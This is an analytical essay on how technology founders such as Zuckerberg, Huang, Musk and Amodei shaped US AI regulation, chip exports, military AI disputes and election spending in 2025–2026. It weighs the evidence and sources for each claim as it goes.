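In July Hassabis proposed a new standards body for AI, and over the summer he described the idea to White House officials. He modelled it on FINRA, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, American stockbrokers. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and reports to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which summarised a Business Insider report. FINRA has almost no role in approving new investment products, whereas White House officials wanted the AI body to test advanced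 models before wide release.

The administration circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Reports disagree about when the founders called Trump, but the most likely order of events is given below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Hassabis publishes his proposal |
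| Mid-August | Senior officials present the plan to Trump and to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Week of 17 August | Zuckerberg and Trump discuss it by phone |
| By 27 August | The draft order has stalled |
| 2–4 September | Officials are still debating the idea |
| By 17 September | Huang, Musk and Zuckerberg have each objected to Trump, and the plan is going nowhere |

The accounts published around 4 September mention only Zuckerberg's call. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) credits the story to Politico, which has the same owner as Business Insider, so the two outlets' versions are probably not independent. On 17 September The Wall Street Journal reported that all three founders had spoken separately to Trump "in recent weeks", according to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026). *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), published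 the same day on an investment site, puts the calls in the previous week, which would be 7–13 September, but gives no source for that date. The August date is more credible for Zuckerberg, though he may have called again.

Zuckerberg's call passes the hoop test because it came before the first report that the order had stalled, but it passes only narrowly, since the order may have been in trouble for some time before journalists found out. Huang's and Musk's conversations have no firm dates. If they took place in September, they can't have caused the stall, although they may have stopped officials from reviving the plan.

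It is also unclear what Zuckerberg asked for. A senior White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another person said Trump had called Zuckerberg, who didn't ask him to change course, only to choose appointees who shared Trump's views on AI. An official who wanted the regulator might exaggerate Zuckerberg's role in stopping it, and someone friendly to Meta might play it down. If Trump made the call, he may have been looking for support for a view he already held.

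The three founders mainly argued that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That is a reasonable worry about a regulator that the leading companies pay for. The argument also suited the founders commercially. Meta and SpaceX trailed those three companies, and Nvidia had $279 billion of supply obligations and needed its customers to keep buying.

Other people also had reasons to stop the regulator. According to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026), Sacks told ministers from the G20 group of large economies on 1 September that he opposed a new regulatory body. At the same meeting, American officials were urging other countries not to set up AI regulators, so creating one at home would have been awkward.

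Trump's decision doesn't seem to have been inevitable, though. Senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more oversight. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called Wiles the "undisputed AI wrangler" in the White House. Support from people this senior gave the plan a real chance, which the founders' objections probably reduced.

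They may not have lowered it by much. TechCentral.ie reported that Wiles and Bessent were the middle camp in May, and that even they wanted it to be voluntary for companies to show the government new models. By early September the only alternative to the FINRA-style body was a voluntary ratings scheme like the one for films, so officials were choosing between two kinds of self-regulation.

### The White House accord

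On 29 September Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House, and six companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch.

According to Gold (2026) in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, Zuckerberg came up with the accord. The idea grew out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to him at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the guests. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that Gold had one main source and two others who confirmed the story, and that Politico then confirmed it with five people. Two of them said that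 Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the phone calls, because several people could have seen a draft that circulated before the lunch. It shows that Zuckerberg influenced the wording, but not that he caused the administration to choose a voluntary agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in his remarks that day that he had urged the meeting "for weeks" (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026). If so, he was asking for it well before the dinner. According to *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump had also promised earlier on the day of the lunch never to stifle the technology's growth. Without Zuckerberg, the executives would probably have left the White House with some other voluntary statement, or with none.

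The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by each company's board. It has no penalties and no timetable, and Trump called it "morally binding". The accord also includes a request from the founders who wanted to slow down, since Amodei had asked for outside evaluators two weeks earlier.

Zuckerberg told reporters that every company's board would independently review the auditors' reports. This is a weak safeguard at Meta and SpaceX, where the founder has enough votes to elect the board. Under Hassabis's plan, an outside body would have set the standards and tested the models. The difference matters most if a founder wants to release a model that the auditors think is dangerous.

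The accord hasn't settled the argument. Its text mentions future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. A week later, Trump had a new task force whose job included reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", in the words of Curi (2026) in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

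### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia has designed weaker chips to stay within the limits. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the weaker chip Nvidia was selling in China was the H20.

In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. On 9 April the broadcaster NPR reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner. The suggestion that Huang had secured this at the dinner was plausible and fitted the known dates, but the report was out of date within a week. According to Nvidia's filing, the government told the company on 9 April that it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion.

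Huang kept lobbying, and argued in public that the controls had failed because they pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. He met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue from these sales and Huang had talked him down to 15%. This is some of the best evidence of a founder's personal effect on any of these decisions, because it comes from the president on the record. But it concerns only the size of the government's share, and Trump may have embellished the bargaining.

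Huang had less success with Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of chips. Trump considered discussing it with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025 but didn't, reportedly because Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials objected. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is older than Blackwell but much more powerful than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2026 that allowed such sales case by case.

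Trade talks with China are the main rival explanation for the July reversal. China had restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of a deal to get the magnets. Sacks also agreed with Huang that selling chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The administration allowed the sales despite Amodei's strong objections.

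Huang asked for much the same thing throughout 2025 but got different answers in April, July, October and December. His access to Trump can't explain all of those changes, because he had it before both the refusals and the approvals. The state of the trade talks and the views of other officials probably mattered more. Huang may still have made a difference by repeating the request, so that Trump had something ready to offer when a bargain with China became attractive.

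Huang had no control over China's response. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few in the months after the reversal. In September 2026, the Trump administration was still debating what should replace President Biden's "diffusion rule", a set of worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and models. Trump had withdrawn the rule in May 2025.

### Musk and the Gulf data centres

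During Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. OpenAI was to be a major user, and G42, an Emirati AI company, would build OpenAI's part of the site.

The Wall Street Journal reported later that month that Musk had tried to change the arrangement. He was angry that Altman would benefit, and he joined Trump's tour after learning that Altman was going. He complained to Sacks and other officials, and told G42 that Trump wouldn't approve the plan unless it included xAI. Trump and his officials reviewed the terms again and went ahead anyway.

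Few founders have ever been better placed to lobby than Musk, who had spent more than anyone else on Trump's election and was still working for the White House. But he failed, probably because Trump and Sacks wanted to announce the deal before the trip ended, and reopening the terms would have put that at risk. Delaying or weakening a domestic rule was much easier for Trump, since he could present it as protecting American companies.

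Musk's failure is especially useful evidence because unsuccessful lobbying rarely becomes public. If journalists mostly hear about requests that seem to have worked, founders will look more persuasive than they are. Musk couldn't take the opportunity away from Altman, but six months later, in November 2025, xAI announced its own large data centre in Saudi Arabia with the state-backed company Humain.

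### Founders and officials who already agreed

Sacks had a clear position on all of these decisions, and so did at least one founder.

| Decision | Founders who wanted this result | Founders or companies that wanted something else | Sacks's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales to China, July 2025 | Huang | Amodei | In favour |
| Abu Dhabi campus goes ahead, May 2025 | Altman, Huang | Musk | In favour |
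| Weaker review of new models, May–June 2026 | Musk, Zuckerberg | OpenAI | In favour |
| No FINRA-style regulator, August–September 2026 | Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg | Hassabis | In favour |
| Voluntary accord, September 2026 | Zuckerberg, Huang | Amodei, who signed but wanted more | In favour |

Sacks's side won every time, whether or not Musk was on it. This suggests that having an ally who already advised Trump mattered more than a founder's money or fame. It is also the best evidence for the view that officials already wanted these results and the founders only gave them an occasion to act.

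Sacks may not have caused this pattern either. He and Trump had similar views, so Trump could have made the same decisions on his own. Five decisions is also a small sample, and journalists picked them out because founders were involved. Sacks's formal position weakened during 2026. He gave up day-to-day work on AI, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described influence shifting to Lutnick and others. The decisions kept going his way, which suggests that his informal access or Trump's own opinion mattered more than his job.

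Even where officials already agreed with the founders, industry may have influenced them earlier. Sacks had worked with Musk at the payments company PayPal, and the hosts of *All-In*, a technology podcast Sacks co-hosts, supplied the White House with ideas and job candidates, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). In March 2026 Trump also put Zuckerberg and Huang, but not Musk or Altman, on a technology advisory council, according to *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026). The founders may have had more effect on who advised Trump than on any one decision, and looking only at the last phone call before a decision would miss that influence.

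Still, the founders probably made some difference. Trump was ready to sign in May 2026 but didn't do so that day. Zuckerberg wrote the first draft of a document that six companies signed. Founders seem to have the most influence when officials are divided and Trump is already inclined to agree, and even then they mainly affect timing and wording. Both can matter a lot, because AI can change considerably in a few months and a first draft often limits what the final text says.

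Most of what is known about the private conversations comes from anonymous sources. Officials who lost an argument may prefer to blame a billionaire, and a founder's staff may want customers and investors to think he influences the president. A government official told Axios in May that "everyone hates each other in the political tech space". A story is no more reliable for appearing in several outlets if they all depend on the same two or three people.

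White House call logs and memos would be much better evidence. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request them starting five years after a president leaves office, which for Trump means January 2034 if he serves out his term. He can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years.

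## Disputes over military use: Starlink and Anthropic

In most of those decisions, a founder wanted something from the government, but in disputes over military use, a founder has refused something a military wanted. Ukraine couldn't make Musk extend Starlink service in 2022. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon shut Anthropic out of defence contracts and signed up a competitor.

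### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk switched it on over Ukraine in February 2022, two days after Russia invaded and within hours of a public request from a Ukrainian minister. Ukrainian troops soon relied on it to communicate, fly drones and aim artillery.

That September, Ukraine sent explosive drone boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The boats depended on Starlink and lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk at first stated that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that SpaceX had never switched it on, and that he had refused an emergency request to do so because it would have made the company "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson corrected his account. Musk also said that American sanctions kept Starlink out of Crimea,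 and that he would have activated it on President Biden's orders. Biden apparently never gave such an order, so we can't tell whether Musk would have complied.

In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people who knew of the order, that Musk had told a SpaceX engineer in late September 2022 to cut Starlink coverage in areas that Ukraine was trying to retake, including parts of the Kherson region, and that staff switched off at least 100 terminals. Ukrainian sources told Reuters that troops lost contact with each other and failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav, though Ukraine retook the town that autumn. SpaceX called the report inaccurate and pointed to an earlier statement that it was fully committed to serving Ukraine. Musk didn't reply to Reuters. In March 2025 he had written that Starlink would never turn off its terminals, however much he disagreed with Ukraine's policy.

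Soldiers had complained of outages at the time, which fits Reuters's report but doesn't prove it. SpaceX restricted coverage near the front to stop Russian troops from using it, so advancing Ukrainians could lose their connection without a new order from Musk. If Reuters's sources are right, he withdrew a service in the middle of a battle, which is much more serious than declining to extend it to Crimea.

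Governments first tried to reduce their dependence on Musk's goodwill by paying SpaceX. The company told the Pentagon in September 2022 that it couldn't keep funding the service, which it expected to cost nearly $400 million over the next year. The Pentagon announced a contract in June 2023. By Isaacson's account, SpaceX also sold the US military full control over some Starlink equipment, so that Musk would no longer decide how to use it. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry began blocking terminals that weren't on an approved list, which cut off Russian troops who had been using the service.

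Finding another supplier has been much slower. In March 2025 Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said his country was paying about $50 million a year for Ukraine's Starlink service and would look elsewhere if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk replied that there was "no substitute for Starlink", which was largely true. A month later the French company Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink, and hoped to add 5,000 to 10,000 with German funding. France and Britain have since put more money into Eutelsat. The European Union has also ordered its own network of about 290 satellites, but doesn't expect full service until around 2030, eight years after the Crimea refusal.

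### The Pentagon's demand and Amodei's two exclusions

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the Anthropic dispute because the judge, Rita Lin, could read both sides' emails. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

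Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these limits were only contractual. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and couldn't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. Amodei therefore had far less practical control than Musk, whose staff could switch off Starlink area by area.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a new platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't protect people much.

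The Pentagon held that a company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, later said that Anthropic had told officials at a December meeting to call it in real time if they needed an exception. That would be a bad arrangement in a war. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond these limits, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

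On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions or designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar its products from defence contracts on security grounds. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was indispensable and the second that it was dangerous.

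Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed this wider ban.

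OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government*, reports that OpenAI accepted use for "any lawful purpose", but in a contract that cited current laws or policies barring fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. This is weaker protection than Anthropic wanted, because policies can change. Many users dropped ChatGPT for Claude in protest, so Anthropic gained some business by refusing the Pentagon, though it also lost some.

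### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth's formal designation on 3 March relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early decision | 26 March: blocks the designation and Trump's ban for the time being | 8 April: refuses to pause the designation |
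| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Free speech and due process | Government violated both | No violation |
| Latest status | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic's request for a rehearing pending in November |

Lin's March injunction didn't require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic, and the Pentagon remained free to find other contractors, as Semafor noted. The D.C. Circuit judges accepted in April that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they gave more weight to the dangers of managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). After those two decisions, Anthropic could work with other federal agencies, but defence contractors couldn't use Claude on defence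 contracts.

In her August ruling, Lin found that the Pentagon's case rested entirely on a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government abandoned that claim once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to delivered models, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. She also cited an email about a new contract that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here", which suggests that he did not suspect Anthropic of sabotage.

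Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin ruled that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. The 2018 law instead refers to "any person" and adds "otherwise manipulate". The D.C. Circuit majority decided that manipulation needn't involve bad intentions, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

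CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that the decision allows ordinary licence terms to count as a security risk. It has an obvious interest, but the worry is reasonable. Many software suppliers restrict how customers use their products, and on the majority's reading few could be sure of avoiding designation.

Because the two laws are worded differently, both courts could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Their constitutional rulings conflict, however. Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

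For now, one valid designation is enough for the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael said on 3 September, a week after losing in California, that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

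The designation hasn't crippled Anthropic. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Anthropic still went ahead with its record share sale in November. One reason is that Lin's injunction blocked the broadest measures within a month, before most customers had to choose between Anthropic and the government.

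### The June export controls

The second clash concerned Mythos, Anthropic's bug-finding model, and Fable, a version with guardrails for wider release. In June 2026 someone discovered a "jailbreak", a way around the guardrails that could give Fable's users some of Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico story that Kahn cites. Amodei declined, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision".

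The Commerce Department then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to disable Mythos for all users for two weeks, presumably because it couldn't reliably exclude foreigners. The Pentagon dispute never affected customers this immediately.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak unlocked only some of Mythos's abilities. More than 100 independent security experts signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, arguing that other AI models could already do the same things and that defenders needed the tools. Kahn thinks Anthropic was probably right on the technical question. But Anthropic had warned that Mythos was dangerous, which made it harder for the company to reassure officials. The government also had to decide before anyone could know how much damage the jailbreak might do.

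Amodei stepped back from the talks after the first phone calls. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and then put its co-founder Tom Brown and its head of policy, Sarah Heck, in charge of negotiations. Heck had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June and lifted those on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic strengthened its guardrails. The company changed its negotiators and its guardrails in the same two weeks, so either change could have been decisive.

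### A policy disagreement or a personal one?

The government may have treated Anthropic harshly because of a real policy disagreement, or because officials disliked a chief executive who wouldn't court the president. The policy explanation accounts well for how the Pentagon dispute began. On 9 January Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic would have faced the demand whoever ran the company. Writing for a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

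A policy disagreement doesn't explain the severity of the government's response. The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Trump's order also applied to civilian agencies such as the Treasury, which had no stake in autonomous weapons. And if Michael really thought a deal was very close on 4 March, the remaining disagreement was small.

Officials attacked Amodei personally. Michael called him a liar with "a God-complex", and Hegseth told Congress in April that Amodei was "an ideological lunatic". Most of these insults came during or after the contract dispute, so the hostility may have resulted from it. David Sacks's attacks are better evidence that the hostility came first, because he was already criticising Anthropic in October 2025. But he was angry about its support for state AI laws, which is also a policy disagreement. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and the administration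 still gave his company a large defence agreement the following July, so political dislike alone evidently wasn't enough to make it punish Anthropic.

In an angry message to staff that later leaked, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", while OpenAI's leaders had done both. His other reasons were partly about policy: Anthropic's support for regulation, its frankness about issues such as job losses, and its refusal to give up the two exclusions. He later apologised for the tone.

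The government cited the message in court, but it can't have caused the designation unless officials had seen it before it was published. Amodei wrote it on 27 February, and The Information published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth made the designation final. Lin found no sign that officials knew about it before then.

OpenAI got a contract while Anthropic got a ban, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Trump's super PAC. But OpenAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms, so comparing the two companies can't separate the effect of Brockman's donation from the effect of accepting the terms. The same problem arises in June, when OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable. A better test would be a company that flattered Trump and rejected the Pentagon's terms, but there doesn't seem to be one. Courting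 Trump also has its limits, since Zuckerberg worked hard at it and still couldn't get the government to drop its antitrust case against Meta.

The administration may have responded so severely because it wanted to punish open defiance and warn other suppliers. This explanation differs slightly from the other two and is better documented. Michael's memo says Anthropic had become an unacceptable risk partly because it was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth first threatened the designation only after the dispute had become public, and Trump acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Amodei's lack of friends in the White House probably made things worse, since few people there had a reason to argue for a milder response. There is much less evidence that donations or praise would have saved him. Despite the hostility, Anthropic still cooperated to some extent,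 signing the White House accord four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit.

### What gives a founder leverage

The outcome of both disputes depended largely on how quickly the state could find another supplier. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI proved him right three days later. In 2022, Ukraine had no other supplier and no legal power over an American company.

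When Musk and Trump quarreled in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided they couldn't cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA depended on the company. Musk had insulted the president far more directly than Amodei ever did, but the government had no replacement for his rockets.

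Anthropic also regained some leverage when it had an unusual model, Mythos, to offer. In April, weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using the model. This advantage is much less durable than SpaceX's. OpenAI nearly matched Mythos on cybersecurity the same month, while Europe expects to need until 2030 to build an alternative to Starlink.

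The government's legal power can outweigh even the leverage a company gets from a unique product, as it did in June with the export controls. The government can also act faster than the courts. The Commerce Department's controls took Mythos offline at once, whereas Anthropic waited more than five months for Lin's final ruling. A company with less money, or without an early injunction, might have had to give in even if the government was acting illegally.

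Amodei's refusal showed that founders have a real choice. OpenAI and Anthropic faced much the same demand in the same week, and only OpenAI accepted. But his refusal probably had little effect on what the American military can do with AI, because OpenAI was ready to supply it. It might have mattered much more if the other companies had refused too. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, but only in a personal capacity.

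## Political spending and its results

Founders who can't persuade current officials can try to get different ones elected. Several have spent heavily on American elections since 2024, often through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. These committees have to publish their donors and spending, so the sums are easier to establish than what a founder told the president by phone, but the effect of the spending is much less clear.

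### Whose preferences policy follows

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) collected 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002 that pollsters had asked the public about. They checked whether the government made each change within four years. Changes favoured by about 20% of people at the 90th percentile of income happened about 18% of the time, while those favoured by 80% happened about 45% of the time. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of these affluent people and of organised interest groups, the views of people on middle incomes made almost no difference.

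The main criticism is that the two income groups mostly want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of the 185 proposals where the groups disagreed. With a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, that can't be distinguished from an even split. Gilens and Page reply that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no real influence. It is similarly difficult to judge how much founders influenced officials who already agreed with them.

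The 90th percentile was also a household income of only about $146,000, so the study provides little evidence about billionaires. For *Billionaires and Stealth Politics* (2018), Page, Jason Seawright and Matthew Lacombe searched for everything the 100 richest Americans had said in public over about ten years on taxes, Social Security and several other issues. Nearly all had said nothing about Social Security policy, although many gave money to politicians and groups that wanted to cut taxes and benefits. The few who spoke up often, such as Warren Buffett, were not typical.

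Many technology founders seem to share an unusual set of political views. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra (2019) surveyed more than 600 technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, and compared them with campaign donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, as Democratic donors did, but were much more hostile to regulation. Computer science students differed from biology students in a similar way. The students had no companies to protect, so the dislike of regulation probably comes partly from outlook and not just from business interest.

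That survey predates ChatGPT, and few of the people in it were nearly as rich as Musk or Zuckerberg. Still, it suggests that if one technology founder replaced another, the new one would often oppose regulation too. Amodei is a clear exception.

### Musk's money and Trump's committees

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 election, mainly through his own super PAC, according to the LPE Project. Trump won and gave Musk a role in the White House. Nobody can show that the money decided the election, but a winning candidate can credit a donor even if the donor's spending wasn't decisive.

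Other founders gave to Trump after he had won. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* (2026). Altman gave $1 million to the inaugural fund, and a startup he co-founded gave MAGA Inc. $5 million. Public Citizen campaigns against corporate money in politics and is selective about whom it reports on, but it takes such figures largely from public disclosures.

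*AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the executives at the White House lunch in September 2026, their families and their companies had given $227 million to Trump's campaign, committees and pet projects, including legal settlements that benefited him. Musk accounted for $105 million, Zuckerberg for $23 million and Huang for $1 million.

Musk was also by far the biggest donor in the 2026 midterm elections. He gave more than $400 million, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Much of it went to the Texas Senate race between Republican Ken Paxton and Democrat James Talarico. On 9 September, Musk gave $75 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main Republican super PAC for Senate races. A day later, the fund passed $75 million to a new group supporting Paxton. Two weeks after that, Musk gave the fund another $83 million and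 it passed the same amount to the group, according to *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (ABC News, 2026).

Talarico won by about 10 points, so even if Musk's money had cut his margin by three points, it would not have changed who won the seat. The money may have had some effect in other states, because the fund could support Paxton without taking resources from Republicans there. Musk may also have helped Talarico a little by giving him a campaign theme. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) describes an advertisement in which Talarico stood before a wall of televisions showing Musk's attacks on him.

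Some of this spending had aims other than AI policy. Most of Musk's political spending went to Republicans in general, and his super PAC said it wanted to save the country from becoming "socialist, woke and borderless".

### The two AI networks

Two networks of super PACs formed specifically to influence AI policy. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

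The Brockmans promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. They paid half. At the end of September 2026, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from staff. OpenAI's employees had already overruled its board in 2023, and here they seem to have limited how one of its founders spent his own money.

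Public First's links to Anthropic are less direct than headlines suggest. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei personally gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections. The condition may have little practical effect, because a group that has $20 million of its own and receives another $20 million for education only can move its own money from education to elections. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the other side's spending.

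Curi found that the two networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided the subject of AI. This looks a lot like the stealth politics that Page, Seawright and Lacombe described. It also means that a voter could see the advertisements and vote as the donors hoped without expressing an opinion about AI.

### Why the published totals differ

Newspapers have put the industry's political spending in this election cycle at anywhere from about $50 million to more than $300 million. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things.

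| Figure | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First | Spending in primaries only |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs | Spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle |
| $112 million | AI and crypto super PACs | Spending on the general election only |
| $250 million | AI and crypto super PACs | Spending over the whole cycle |
| $321 million | AI and crypto super PACs | Money raised by May 2026, whether or not they had spent it |

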